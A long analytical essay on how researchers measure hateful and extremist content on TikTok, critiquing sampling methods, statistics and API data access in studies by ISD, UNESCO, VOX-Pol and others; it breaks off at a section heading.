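TikTok first responded that it had found no violation in any of the 50 cases. The researchers' opening summary gives only this result, and the later bans appear in the body of the report. *TikTok hosts pro-Nazi network of accounts, new research finds*, a Euronews article by Desmarais (2024), likewise mentions the 50 rejected reports but not the 23 bans. The full result is still poor for TikTok, which needed more than a month to deal with over half of a list of openly Nazi accounts it had been given.

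It is less clear whether the reports led to the bans, because TikTok might have found the 23 accounts anyway. Doctor and colleagues had another 150 accounts on their list that were not part of this test. Tracking how many of those TikTok banned in the same month could have shown whether reporting made a difference.

TikTok responded that it removes more than 98% of hateful content before anyone reports it (Bay News 9, 2024). Both this claim and ISD's result can be true, because the 98% is a share of the content TikTok removed and excludes anything it left up.

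### The 2024 series and the problem of trends

In September 2024 ISD published two more studies, using data from the previous year. According to ISD's *TikTok series* (2024), a methods note, researchers searched by hand for English keywords and followed links between accounts only "in some instances". They used a version of the *Hatescape* codebook and discarded some videos that colleagues reviewed and judged not to meet the definitions.

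For *TikTok and White Supremacist Content*, O'Connor and Holt (2024) took about 20 hours to find 90 users who had posted white supremacist material. They collected 126 videos in August 2023, but 18 were unavailable when they returned to archive them a few days later, leaving 108 videos from 75 accounts. All 108 promoted white supremacy because the researchers collected only videos that did. Thirty-seven supported a named extremist or group, including 12 that supported the Christchurch attacker. O'Connor and Holt report these 37 videos as 47% of the sample, but 37 of 108 is 34%.

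They also found that TikTok had blocked searches for the names of some mass murderers, but its own search bar suggested altered spellings that led to videos praising extremists. A few examples are enough to show that a fault like this exists.

Cooper and Reyes (2024), in *TikTok and Anti-Migrant & Anti-Refugee Content*, looked for hostility to migrants and refugees in the United States. They collected 104 videos in October and November 2023 and judged that 85 broke TikTok's rules on hate speech and the rest broke its rules on misinformation or harassment. After 29 days, only four of the 104 had become unavailable. The most popular video had 11.2 million views, but its account had just 6,200 followers, so most of its audience must have been non-followers, who probably found it through recommendations.

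None of these videos openly incited violence, but some comments under them called for migrants to be shot. Cooper and Reyes picked out 155 comments that seemed to break the rules and found that 32 promoted violence. Those 32 are about a fifth of the selected comments and about one in 5,000 of the roughly 168,000 comments on the videos. Neither figure is a reliable rate unless we know how many comments Cooper and Reyes read.

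O'Connor and Holt state that they make no claim about the total amount of hateful content on TikTok. They are less careful about change over time, describing the median number of views in their sample, 6,097, as a significant increase on the 503 in *Hatescape*. A comparison with Cooper and Reyes shows why that conclusion is unreliable.

| Study | Subject | Collected | Videos | Median views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
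| O'Connor | all kinds of hate and extremism | June 2021 | 1,030 | 503 |
| O'Connor and Holt | white supremacy | August 2023 | 108 | 6,097 |
| Cooper and Reyes | hostility to migrants | October–November 2023 | 104 | 40,800 |

The last two samples come from the same organisation and year and used nearly the same method, yet their medians differ almost sevenfold. Hateful videos are very unlikely to have become seven times as popular between August and October, so the subject and the choice of keywords can evidently change the median greatly. They could also account for much of the twelvefold difference between 2021 and 2023.

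Another reason for caution is that ISD relied more on following links in 2021. Following links leads to obscure accounts, whereas searching tends to bring up videos that are already popular. The 2023 sample also had a larger share of older videos, which had more time to gather views.

A second comparison is even weaker. O'Connor and Holt report that 72 of their 108 videos (about two thirds) expressed a further form of hatred or extremism, up from a third in 2021. But 72 is the sum of their four extra categories (37 videos glorifying extremists, 15 anti-Muslim, 10 antisemitic and 10 anti-migrant). They say some videos were in more than one category, so the actual number of videos must be lower.

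### Recreated attacks and the True Crime Community

The most recent investigations concern the True Crime Community. PERIL's *True Crime and Gore Networks in NVE Incidents* (2026), a brief from an extremism research lab at American University, describes it as a large online subculture interested in real crimes. Most members listen to podcasts or discuss cases. A fringe of fans treat mass killers as celebrities, make art about them and romanticise their attacks. PERIL compares this to how some white supremacists revere terrorists as saints.

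The Global Project Against Hate and Extremism (GPAHE), an American campaign group, warned in March 2026 that the fringe was moving to TikTok from older platforms such as Tumblr. *TikTok Serving as a Refuge for a Fandom Encouraging the Next School* (GPAHE, 2026) describes memes, edited clips and AI-generated videos that glorify killers. *The Virtual Recreation of Extremist Violence on TikTok*, which GPAHE published in October 2026, describes users who restage white supremacist attacks in a virtual-reality game and post the recordings. These users reproduce the weapons, places and neo-Nazi symbols of real attacks, and some simulate attacks on schools or on LGBTQ+ people.

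Eight days later, GPAHE announced in *Following Intervention, TikTok Removes 37 Videos Linked to White Supremacist Attacks* (2026) that TikTok had taken down 37 videos and seven accounts after further reports from the group and from the Greek Helsinki Monitor, a human rights organisation. The removals do not show what share of such videos TikTok catches without outside help, or how many remain.

O'Connor found three recreations of attacks on TikTok in 2021, and Doctor and colleagues found more in 2024. Tell MAMA, a British organisation that monitors anti-Muslim hatred, traced an animated version of the Christchurch attack to a TikTok account apparently based in Brazil. TikTok removed that clip in late 2025 but left up other animations of real violence on the same account. Such recreations have remained on TikTok despite years of moderation, but whether they have become more common is unknown,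 because each group was looking for something slightly different.

In ISD's *TikTok and the mainstreaming of the True Crime Community* (November 2026), the analyst Cody Zoschak links the community to 33 attacks or foiled plots in the United States since the start of 2024. ISD had counted 15 by October 2025, so the monthly rate roughly doubled in the following year. Zoschak connects this increase with the community's move from Tumblr, where fans had been largely isolated, to TikTok, where the platform can recommend videos to people who have never looked for them. A later ISD article, *How the true crime community is fueling a global school violence crisis*, extends the argument to school attacks in 15 countries in autumn 2026.

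The explanation is plausible, and the danger does not depend on the number of such videos. PERIL links the community to 47 of the 214 incidents in its database of violence without a clear ideology, and juveniles were responsible for about half of the 47. But the timing alone cannot show that TikTok caused the increase. After ISD described the community in October 2025, police and researchers knew what to look for and may have recognised links they would previously have missed. Zoschak also stresses that attackers copy one another, which could produce a run of attacks whichever platform they used.

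A count that starts from attacks and then examines the attackers' online activity also leaves out everyone who watched the same videos and hurt nobody. To estimate how much TikTok adds to the risk of an attack, researchers would need to know how many such viewers there are and what the attackers had seen on TikTok before they began planning.

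## How much of a topic is hateful: hand-coded samples from hashtags and searches

ISD kept only hateful or extremist videos, so the share of posts on a topic that are hateful can't be calculated from its collections. Other teams collect posts on a topic, including harmless ones, and code them all. Another team can check the resulting share by repeating the search.

Such a share still depends on the chosen hashtags or search terms. Kranz and Beck (2026) write in *Messen, was ist*, an article for the German newspaper Jüdische Allgemeine, that estimates of antisemitism's prevalence often depend more on the method than on reality, and the studies of TikTok support this.

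### Holocaust videos on five platforms

For UNESCO's *History under attack* (2022), researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute studied how much of what people post about the Holocaust denies or distorts it. The United Nations and UNESCO commissioned the work with support from the World Jewish Congress. Denial means claiming that the genocide did not happen, or casting doubt on central facts such as the gas chambers. Distortion is broader and includes celebrating the Holocaust, blaming Jews for it, accusing them of exploiting it and depicting Israel as a Nazi state. It also includes "equating", which means using the Holocaust as a comparison to make a point about something unrelated.

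The researchers listed keywords in English, French, German and Spanish. Some were neutral, such as "Jews" or "Auschwitz", and others were terms that antisemites and Holocaust deniers use. TikTok had no official interface for such searches in July 2021, so the team used an unofficial one to find hashtags matching the keywords, and kept 151. They then coded the top five videos on each hashtag's page, 755 in all.

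Researchers coded 3,848 items across the five platforms, but only 1,028 (27%) were about the Holocaust. The published percentages are shares of those 1,028 items.

| Platform | What the researchers collected | Share denying or distorting the Holocaust |
|---|---|---|
| Telegram | latest messages from channels with a keyword in their title or description | 49% |
| Twitter | recent tweets containing a keyword | 19% |
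| TikTok | top five videos for each hashtag | 17% |
| Facebook | recent posts containing a keyword, from large public pages and groups | 8% |
| Instagram | recent posts containing a keyword, from accounts with over 75,000 followers | 3% |

The sampling methods in the middle column of this table differ almost as much as the results in the last, so the table is not a reliable ranking of platforms. Someone who names a Telegram channel after a slogan of Holocaust deniers will probably fill it with denial, so a search of channel names finds a lot of it. Instagram accounts with 75,000 followers risk losing a large audience if they post denial, and the sample leaves out small accounts, which might post more of it. Telegram also had no rule against Holocaust denial, and UNESCO treats the gap between it and Facebook as a sign that moderation can work. Moderation probably explains part of the gap,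 but the study cannot separate its effect from that of the sampling. The researchers advise caution in comparing platforms.

The United Nations press release about the study, *Secretary-General Calls Findings ‘Urgent Wake-Up Call’*, misreports some of the results. It describes all of the almost 4,000 items as related to the Holocaust, when nearly three quarters were not. It also gives the share on Twitter as 15% and the share on Facebook as nearly 10%, neither of which matches the study.

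### What the 17% consists of

UNESCO does not state how many of the 755 TikTok videos were about the Holocaust, but its percentages for the different kinds of distortion fit a total of about 115. On that basis the 17% represents about 20 videos. Fifteen of them equated the Holocaust with something else, four accused Jews of exploiting it and two celebrated or mocked it. No more than one denied it outright. (A video could fall into several categories.)

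Most of the 17% is videos that equate something else with the Holocaust, so the figure does not measure Holocaust denial on TikTok. Comparisons with COVID-19 restrictions were especially common on all the platforms. Comparing a face mask rule to the persecution of Jews is ignorant and offensive, but the person who does it may feel no hostility to Jews. UNESCO accepts that judging such comparisons is partly subjective and that not all distortion is hate speech. Without the videos that only equated, the share would be between 3% and 6%.

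A sample of 115 videos is also small. If the researchers had drawn them at random, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points, giving a range from 10% to 24%. But they took TikTok's top five videos under each hashtag, so the usual formula does not strictly apply. This method usefully shows what a teenager who taps on a hashtag would see first, but it gives an obscure hashtag as many places in the sample as a popular one.

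The choice of keywords also partly determined the result. The researchers aimed for a rough balance between neutral terms and terms associated with antisemitism or denial. Most people who post about the Holocaust presumably do not use deniers' slang, so distortion was more likely to appear in this sample than in a random draw of Holocaust videos. The effect of TikTok's own blocking is harder to predict. TikTok had removed many hashtags, including some as general as the name of Auschwitz, so the researchers could not reach either the denial or the history lessons under those tags.

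One researcher coded each item and a second checked every decision. This catches mistakes, but the second researcher may be inclined to accept a decision they can already see, and the procedure produces no measure of inter-coder agreement. The results for individual languages are even less reliable. For example, French had the highest share of denial and distortion on TikTok, partly because a single antisemitic comedian was popular.

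### Antisemitism under 34 hashtags

The VOX-Pol study was more systematic because Brodersen and Fielitz coded 2,446 posts drawn at random from a known collection of 20,965. They published the full German version, *Portionierter Judenhass*, with Michael Schmidt in the online magazine Machine Against the Rage, according to Stork's *Antisemitismus* (2026).

Coders judged 3% of the posts unambiguously antisemitic and a further 19% ambiguous. The antisemitic share is therefore 3% or 22%, depending on whether the ambiguous posts are counted. The 3% is the safer figure, since few people would dispute those posts, while the 22% includes some jokes by people who may not have known what they were repeating. Even 22% could be too low, because coders would have classed a post as harmless if they missed a veiled reference in it.

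The results also depended on when the posts were collected. The most prominent hashtag in the collection, dominant from autumn 2025, belonged to a series of memes about a mythical Aryan civilisation inside the earth. Users mostly treat these memes as jokes, with AI-generated maps and Nazi flying saucers, and only some of the posts refer to Jews or the Holocaust. A collection that ended in August 2025 would have included far fewer of them. Posts under hashtags about Zionism and against Israel increased in the summer of 2025, which Brodersen and Fielitz tentatively connect with the war between Israel and Iran that June.

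They also found that the ambiguous posts tended to reach more people than the explicit ones. A quarter of the explicit posts had more than about 16,500 views, while a quarter of the ambiguous posts had more than 27,000. This fits their point about the reach of popular jokes, but the difference could have other causes.

TikTok may remove explicit posts sooner, before they gather many views. The explicit group is also small, with about 73 posts if the 3% is a simple share of the 2,446. That is not many for estimating where the top quarter of such an uneven distribution begins.

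The 500-view threshold would have excluded about half of ISD's 2021 videos. If explicit posts fall below the threshold more often than ambiguous ones, the real gap in views is wider than Brodersen and Fielitz report.

### The margin of error and the weights

A random draw has the advantage that researchers can calculate how far chance might have misled them. For a simple random sample of n posts in which a share p is antisemitic, the usual 95% margin of error is

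margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.03 and n = 2,446, the margin is 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points, which gives a range of 2.3% to 3.7%. If the researchers repeated the draw many times, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true share for the whole collection. The margin for the 19% figure is 1.6 points.

Brodersen and Fielitz, however, drew a weighted random sample, in which some posts have a higher chance of selection than others. Researchers often do this so that the sample includes enough posts from small groups. To estimate a share of the whole collection, they then have to weight each post by the inverse of its chance of selection.

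Suppose a collection has 18,000 posts under a general hashtag about Jews and 2,000 under a hashtag from a conspiracy theory, with no overlap. A team codes 1,000 from each and finds 20 antisemitic posts in the first group (2%) and 120 in the second (12%). Of the 2,000 coded posts, 140 are antisemitic, or 7%. But each coded post from the general hashtag represents 18 posts in the collection, while each from the conspiracy hashtag represents two. The estimate for the collection is therefore 20 × 18 + 120 × 2 = 600 antisemitic posts out of 20,000, or 3%.

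The same sample gives 7% or 3%, depending on whether the team applies the weights. Brodersen and Fielitz describe their 3% as a share of the coded posts. If they mean the unweighted share, the share for all 20,965 posts could be higher or lower.

Unequal weights usually widen the margin of error too, because a few heavily weighted posts can move the result. A common approximation, from the statistician Leslie Kish, converts the sample into the number of equally weighted posts that would be about as informative:

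effective n = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If half of the 2,446 posts counted four times as much as the other half, the effective sample size would be about 1,800 and the margin of error would grow from 0.7 to 0.8 points. If the weights were uneven enough to halve the effective sample size, the margin would still be only about 1 point.

The choice of hashtags can change the share of antisemitic posts much more. The next table uses the same imaginary collection and varies only which hashtags the team includes. The third hashtag, for Holocaust education, has 20,000 posts, of which 100 are antisemitic.

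| Hashtags included | Posts | Antisemitic posts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| General and conspiracy | 20,000 | 600 | 3% |
| General only | 18,000 | 360 | 2% |
| Conspiracy only | 2,000 | 240 | 12% |
| All three | 40,000 | 700 | 1.75% |

The share varies almost sevenfold between the rows, even though the platform is the same. Coding more posts would shrink the margin of error within each row but would not remove the differences between rows. The margin of 0.7 points around the VOX-Pol figure therefore applies only to posts from those 34 hashtags that passed the filters for views, language and region. It does not account for the possibility that another team would have chosen different hashtags.

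### Two search words in the same fortnight

*The Image of Israel on X and TikTok After 10/7* (Behar, Biron and colleagues, 2024), a study from Indiana University, grew out of a university course taught by Gunther Jikeli. In his earlier work on tweets, two coders applied the IHRA definition. The team used TikTok's Research API to collect American posts from 1 to 14 October 2024, about a year after Hamas's attack on Israel. One sample consisted of posts with the word "genocide" in the description or hashtags, and the other of posts with "Israel".

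| | "Genocide" sample | "Israel" sample |
|---|---|---|
| Accused Israel of genocide | 57% | 3.5% |
| Accused Israel of war crimes | 11% | 6.5% |
| Made no accusation against Israel | 39.5% | 83.5% |
| Negative towards Israel | 62.5% | 14% |
| Positive towards Israel | 0% | 17.5% |

The share of posts accusing Israel of genocide differed sixteenfold between the samples, even though the platform, country, dates and codebook were the same. A difference is unsurprising because people who use the word "genocide" are often accusing somebody of it. But someone could cite the first column to claim that most TikTok posts about the war accuse Israel of genocide, or the second to claim that hardly any do. In the "Israel" sample, 14.5% of posts had nothing to do with Jews or the country, for instance because somebody was called Israel, and 11% discussed Jewish or Christian scripture.

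The samples that Behar and colleagues call random are only partly so. They asked for the last 100 posts of each day, often received fewer, drew 300 at random from what they had, and then kept the 100 from the accounts with the most followers. The results therefore cover fairly prominent accounts posting late in the day. Even a truly random sample of 100 posts would have a margin of error of about 10 points on the 57%, but the gap between the two columns is too large to be due to chance.

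The team also searched for "Israel" using TikTok's own search function and found a much higher share of accusatory posts than through the Research API. They suggest that TikTok's algorithms may amplify such posts, but they give no figures for this test. A search function that favours popular posts would produce the same result if users liked accusatory videos more. Whatever the cause, studies that use top-ranked results, as UNESCO's did, can find a different share from studies that draw on an archive.

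### Accusations, objections and antisemitism

In the Indiana codebook, coders record accusations against Israel and antisemitism in separate questions, so the 57% is not a share of antisemitic posts. For the antisemitism question, they use the IHRA definition to rate the post on a five-point scale from "confident not antisemitic" to "confident antisemitic", identify the part of the definition that applies, and can tick a box if they disagree with IHRA about the post. This is a good design for a disputed subject because a critic of the IHRA examples could count the posts again without using those examples.

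Behar and colleagues report antisemitism results only for X, formerly Twitter, where they coded the first 75 "top" posts containing the word "Jews" in each of four periods. They judged 27% of the posts antisemitic in September 2023, 28% in the week of the Hamas attack, 51% in May 2024 and 43% in September 2024. Because X determines which posts rank as "top", the rise could partly reflect a change in what X promoted.

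They also counted posts that objected to antisemitism, which made up 12% to 39% of posts, depending on the period. *Hatescape* and similar collections exclude such posts by design. *Antisemitismus auf den Plattformen*, a German-language preprint, argues that quantitative studies should include them as a counterpoint, and that antisemitism is much less prevalent than people generally assume. Counting these posts distinguishes a topic where 28% of posts are antisemitic and 39% object to antisemitism from one where 28% are antisemitic and none object.

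The number of antisemitic posts in the TikTok "genocide" sample depends on a dispute that the coders could not settle. Behar and colleagues describe many of the accusations against Israel as sweeping and defamatory, and see antisemitism and hostility to Israel as increasingly entangled. As evidence, they note that accusations on X were most intense just after the Hamas attack, well before Israel's ground offensive in Gaza. This timing suggests that some users had made up their minds in advance, although Israel was already bombing Gaza that week.

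The opposing view is that accusing a state, even falsely, is weak evidence of the speaker's attitude to Jews. South Africa accused Israel of genocide at the International Court of Justice in December 2023, so a TikTok user in October 2024 could have been repeating a claim that was before a court. The accusation is not one of IHRA's eleven examples. Under either IHRA or Nexus, a coder would need further evidence of antisemitism, and coders will differ in how readily they find it.

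In the "genocide" sample, a team that treated every accusation of genocide as antisemitic would count at least 57% of the posts, while a team that required separate evidence of hostility to Jews might count very few. This difference in definition could affect only 3.5% of the posts in the "Israel" sample. It would also make little difference to UNESCO's TikTok figure, because at most one of the roughly 115 Holocaust videos depicted Israel as a Nazi state.

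## How much of TikTok as a whole: random samples and access to data

To estimate what share of all TikTok posts is hateful, researchers need a random sample of the whole platform, in which every post, whatever its topic, has a known chance of selection. With such a sample, they don't have to choose hashtags or guess which words hateful users favour.

TikTok's search function can't supply a random sample. *The Invasion of Ukraine Viewed through TikTok* (Steel, Parker and Ruths, 2023) found that a hashtag search returned only about the 1,000 most viewed videos. The general search box returned more but matched loosely, so a search for "nato" brought up the anime series *Naruto*. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) reports that only 20–25% of the videos that test accounts found by searching in France, Italy and Sweden contained any of the study's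 keywords for that country in the caption or speech. The For You feed can't supply a random sample either, because it differs for every user.

### Guessing video IDs

In 2025 Benjamin Steel and colleagues found a way to sample TikTok without searching it. Every post has a numerical ID, which appears in its web address. Anyone who requests the address for an ID gets the post if it exists, so a researcher who can guess IDs can sample posts regardless of their content.

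Guessing IDs blindly would almost never work, because an ID is a 64-bit number with about 18 quintillion possible values. But the first 32 bits give the second in which the ID was created, further bits give the millisecond, and the rest distinguish posts from the same millisecond. These last bits could take millions of values, but TikTok uses very few of them. Steel's team narrowed them down to 504 candidates per millisecond, which cover more than 99% of posts.

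An hour contains 3.6 million milliseconds and about 1.8 billion candidate IDs. The team collected 5.2 million posts from one hour of April 2024, roughly one for every 350 candidates. It also sampled one minute from each hour of a day and estimated that users made 269 million posts that day. Multiplying the one-hour count by 24 gives only 125 million. The larger figure may include posts no longer available to download, since TikTok's reply to a request also shows whether a post has been deleted.

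A sample like this includes posts in any language, even those with no caption or very few views. The most common number of views was around 100, well below the 500 that VOX-Pol required. The sample's main weakness is that it covers a single day, so it could easily miss a wartime surge in hateful posting. Sampling a single hour also over-represents countries where people are awake at the time.

Steel's team reported that children appeared in 18% of videos and that 0.5% carried a label for AI-generated content. The team did not measure hate or extremism, and nobody appears to have published such a measurement from a similar sample since. The closest later studies use test accounts. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) used an AI model to label videos from their descriptions alone. The model labelled fewer than 10% of videos as harmful in most of the feeds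 the researchers scrolled through, and about 28% in searches for harm-related terms. Those figures describe what TikTok showed to a few accounts, and "harmful" is a different category from "hateful".

### The arithmetic of rare content

Nobody knows what share of TikTok posts is extremist. If it were one in 10,000, users would post about 27,000 extremist posts a day, out of 269 million in total. But a random sample as large as VOX-Pol's (2,446 posts) would contain only 0.24 extremist posts on average, and 78% of such samples would contain none.

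Finding no extremist posts in a random sample would not show that TikTok has none. If a sample of n posts contains no cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for their share of all posts is roughly 3/n. For 2,446 posts, that is 0.12%, or about one post in 800, which would mean as many as 330,000 extremist posts a day.

The team would have to code about 30,000 posts to have a 95% chance of finding one. To estimate the share to within a fifth of its true value, it would have to code about 960,000. At 30 seconds a post, this would take one coder 8,000 hours, or four years of full-time work. This is a good reason to use topical samples despite their faults. Brodersen and Fielitz found dozens of explicitly antisemitic posts among their 2,446, enough to study what such posts look like.

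Steel's hour of posts is large enough. At one in 10,000 it would contain about 520 extremist posts, but somebody would have to find them among 5.2 million. The obvious solution is a classifier, a program that sorts posts into categories. Suppose it has a recall of 80% and wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts. In a million posts it would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
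| Extremist | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,079 | 989,921 | 1,000,000 |

Only 80 of the 10,079 flagged posts are extremist, a precision of 0.8%. The program flags about 1% of posts, a hundred times the true share. If a headline reported that 1% of TikTok was extremist, almost all the posts behind that figure would be harmless ones the program had wrongly flagged. Human coders face the same problem. If they wrongly called one harmless post in 1,000 extremist, they would make ten such mistakes for every real case in a random sample.

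*Conspiracy Theories and Where to Find Them on TikTok* (Corso, Pierri and de Francisci Morales, 2024) shows the beginning of this effect in tests of small, open AI models on video transcripts. The highest precision fell from 96% when about half the videos concerned conspiracy theories to 77% when about one in nine did. At the error rates implied by the second test, if one video in 10,000 concerned conspiracy theories, fewer than 0.3% of the flags would be correct. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, but for half its flags to be correct at that prevalence, a program with 80% recall could wrongly flag only about one harmless post in 12,500.

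### Correcting for the mistakes

If researchers know how often a program makes mistakes, they can try to correct its count. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard formula in 1978, for medical screening tests:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Here p is the true share of extremist posts and q is the share the program flags. Recall is 80% in the example, and specificity, the share of harmless posts that the program leaves alone, is 99%. The formula comes from adding up the two kinds of flag:

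q = p × recall + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The first term is the correct flags and the second is the false ones. Solving for p gives the correction. In the example, q is 0.010079, so p is 0.000079 / 0.79, or 0.0001, which is the correct rate of one in 10,000.

The team would not know the specificity exactly. When extremist posts are rare, the share of posts flagged is only slightly larger than the share flagged by mistake. The top line of the formula is the difference between the two, so a small error in the specificity can make the estimate badly wrong. The next table shows what happens if the true specificity is 99% but the team assumes a slightly different value. The last column applies the same program to something common, such as the presence of children in a video.

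| Specificity assumed | Corrected share when the truth is 0.01% | Corrected share when the truth is 18% |
|---|---|---|
| 98.9% | −0.12% | 17.9% |
| 99.0% | 0.01% | 18.0% |
| 99.1% | 0.14% | 18.1% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point hardly affects the estimate for children, but it makes the estimated share for extremism either negative, which is impossible, or about 14 times too high.

The team could measure specificity more accurately by labelling more harmless posts by hand, but even 10,000 would leave a margin of error of about 0.2 points, twice the error in the table. To get the corrected share to within half its true value, the team would have to label about 24 million harmless posts. It could reach the same accuracy without the program by hand-coding a random sample of 154,000 posts, provided the coders made no mistakes.

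Having people check everything the program flags makes more sense. For Steel's hour, they would review about 52,000 posts, which would take 440 hours at 30 seconds each, and would find about 416 of the 520 extremist posts. That count is a dependable minimum. Estimating the full total also requires the program's recall, the share of extremist posts it flags, which is hard to measure because the 104 missed posts are scattered among more than five million unflagged ones.

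### A random sample with too many Saturdays

Few teams can check billions of candidate IDs, so many use the Research API. It returns data about videos, comments and accounts, such as descriptions, hashtags, dates and view counts. A research organisation can make 1,000 requests a day, each covering up to 30 days of posts and returning up to 100 items. The daily maximum of 100,000 items would be large enough for a random sample, but the API does not provide one.

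Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2024), in *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API*, tested the API by requesting videos from every month between 2018 and 2023. They made the requests on 15 days in January 2024. They could have received more than a million videos but got 577,517, partly because the API counts deleted and private videos towards the total without returning them. More than 55% of the videos were posted on a Saturday, compared with about 14% expected in a random sample. No videos came from some days of the month, such as the 15th. Users don't post in this pattern, and the researchers suspected a fault in the API.

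A search of the same data for nine hashtags about well-known conspiracy theories found only three, all very rare. The 99% confidence intervals were on the order of 0.001%. But these intervals account only for chance variation in a properly random sample, and the surplus of Saturdays shows that this sample was not properly random.

Corso and colleagues' conspiracy study is the closest to a platform-wide measurement of harmful content through the API. They collected about 1.5 million videos at least a minute long, posted in the United States from 2021 to 2023. They started from ten conspiracy terms, such as "illuminati", and used a program to find hashtags used in similar contexts, which produced 197 hashtags. After watching five videos for each, they kept 92 hashtags that were openly conspiratorial and 28 that looked innocent but served as signals among believers. They then counted the videos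 with at least one of these 120 hashtags, leaving out any that also used a rejected hashtag.

The result was 1,363 videos, or 0.09% of the collection. The monthly share peaked at 0.2% in 2021 and later settled at around 0.1%. To convert this into a number of videos, the researchers estimated how many long videos existed from how often the API returned the same one twice:

M = N / (1 − N₁/K)

K is the number of videos drawn, N is the number of different videos among them, N₁ is the number drawn exactly once, and M is the estimated total. If 1,000 draws produce 900 videos once and 50 videos twice, N is 950 and M is 950 / (1 − 900/1,000), or 9,500. If the API favours some videos, repeats come up too often and M is too low. Corso and colleagues treat their estimate as a minimum, and it implies about 1,000 new conspiracy videos a month by 2023.

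The true number could be much higher, because the method misses every conspiracy video that uses none of the chosen hashtags. As a check, the researchers watched 100 videos that the hashtags had marked as conspiratorial and 100 others. Their labels agreed with the hashtags with a kappa of 0.81, which means about 19 disagreements in 200. That is a good result for the marked videos, but 100 unmarked videos are too few to estimate how many conspiracy videos the hashtags missed. Just one conspiracy video among those 100 would suggest a share of 1% among unmarked videos, more than ten times the share the hashtags found.

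The figure also applies only to videos that last at least a minute. Corso and colleagues took two more samples of about 10,000 American videos each, from just before and just after May 2023, and found that 0.4% and then 1.0% were that long. Their result is therefore that openly tagged conspiracy videos made up at least about one in 1,000 of these longer videos, which were a small part of American TikTok.

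### Missing posts and wrong view counts

View counts from the API were unreliable for a long time. *Beyond the margin of error* (Pearson, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes how two teams compared API data with TikTok's website, one for videos about tobacco and the other for videos about elections. In data collected before July 2024, the API regularly gave view counts several orders of magnitude too low. A share of views calculated from such data would be meaningless, even if the researchers had coded every post correctly. The API also left out videos that anyone could watch on the website and made errors when filtering by username.

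Some omissions from the API follow from TikTok's own rules. *TikTok's Research API* (Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), a report from the campaign and research group AI Forensics, lists creators under 18, accounts in Canada and new videos that TikTok has not yet indexed, which can take 48 hours. The API also would not return data for one in eight of about 260,000 videos from volunteers' viewing histories, although the missing videos were publicly available. Many of these were advertisements or came from Canada, but thousands of others were missing for no clear reason.

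Researchers can only discover such gaps by comparing the API's results with an independent list of posts. A team that simply asks the API for every video with a certain hashtag has no such list. Change over time has also been difficult to study. *Issues with the TikTok Research API and its effect on researchers* (Coelho, Barthelemess and Geissler, 2024) describes frequent server errors in requests for older data, which made some periods difficult or impossible to study.

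For studies of hate, deleted posts matter most. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) ran a test account that watched mainly political videos before Germany's February 2025 election. They recorded every post TikTok recommended to the account, then looked the posts up through the API and could retrieve about 75%. By 4 March, 54% of the political posts were still online, compared with 79% of the others. Users also delete their own posts, so TikTok did not necessarily remove the missing ones. But if hateful posts disappear faster than harmless ones, whoever removes them, an API sample will understate how much hate people posted.

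For example, suppose a million new posts include 100 extremist ones, and that 60 of those and a fifth of the harmless ones disappear before researchers collect their sample. The API would then contain 40 extremist posts among about 800,000, half the original share. A post that disappears within 48 hours may never enter the API, even if people watched it thousands of times. TikTok also requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete anything that is no longer available, so another team may be unable to check how the deleted material was coded.

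### Who can get the data

Article 40(12) of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers access to publicly accessible data for work on "systemic risks", which include illegal content. Very large platforms are those with more than 45 million users in the EU (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*). The law does not clearly define publicly accessible data, which leaves platforms room to decide what to include.

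TikTok offers academics the Research API and directs other researchers to its Virtual Compute Environment, where they run their analyses on TikTok's systems. Entrena-Serrano and colleagues report that TikTok can monitor this work and that its employees check larger queries before releasing the results. Unlike the API, the environment includes posts by minors. The Slovak research institute KInIT asked for the API but received only the restricted environment. KInIT's *When Research APIs Close the Door* describes login details that did not work and days when the whole system was down.

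The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). TikTok responded that loosening its safeguards could conflict with EU privacy law (Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*). If the final finding goes against TikTok, it could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

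The Commission settled the advertising part of the case in December 2025 by accepting binding commitments from TikTok, but the investigation of data access continued, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. Its latest step, in November 2026, was a preliminary finding about the For You feed. The Commission appears to have made no final decision on data access since.

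The European Commission's case against X suggests what could follow for TikTok. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for giving researchers too little access to data, and approved the company's plan to comply in July 2026 (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026).

Since 29 October 2025, vetted researchers have been able to request certain non-public data under a separate part of Article 40. This newer route could be more useful for measuring prevalence because, in principle, a team could ask TikTok for a random sample of posts from its own records, including removed posts, with accurate view counts. That would avoid guessing IDs and the API's faults, but the team would depend on TikTok to draw the sample properly.

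The United States has no equivalent law, so access there depends largely on what the companies choose to offer. The Research API covered American posts in May 2025, before the joint venture took over. Researchers who want those posts now have to check which company grants access and whether the API still includes them. American academics can try to use Article 40 for research on risks in the EU, but it gives them no right to data for a study of hate in the United States.

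## What test accounts are shown

Every For You feed is different, so even a perfect random sample of TikTok's posts would not show what any one person sees. Researchers study feeds by setting up test accounts and recording what TikTok recommends or returns in searches. TikTok showed hateful videos to several teams' accounts within an hour or two. It is much harder to find out how often that happens to real people, or whether the recommendations make anyone more extreme.

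### How a test works

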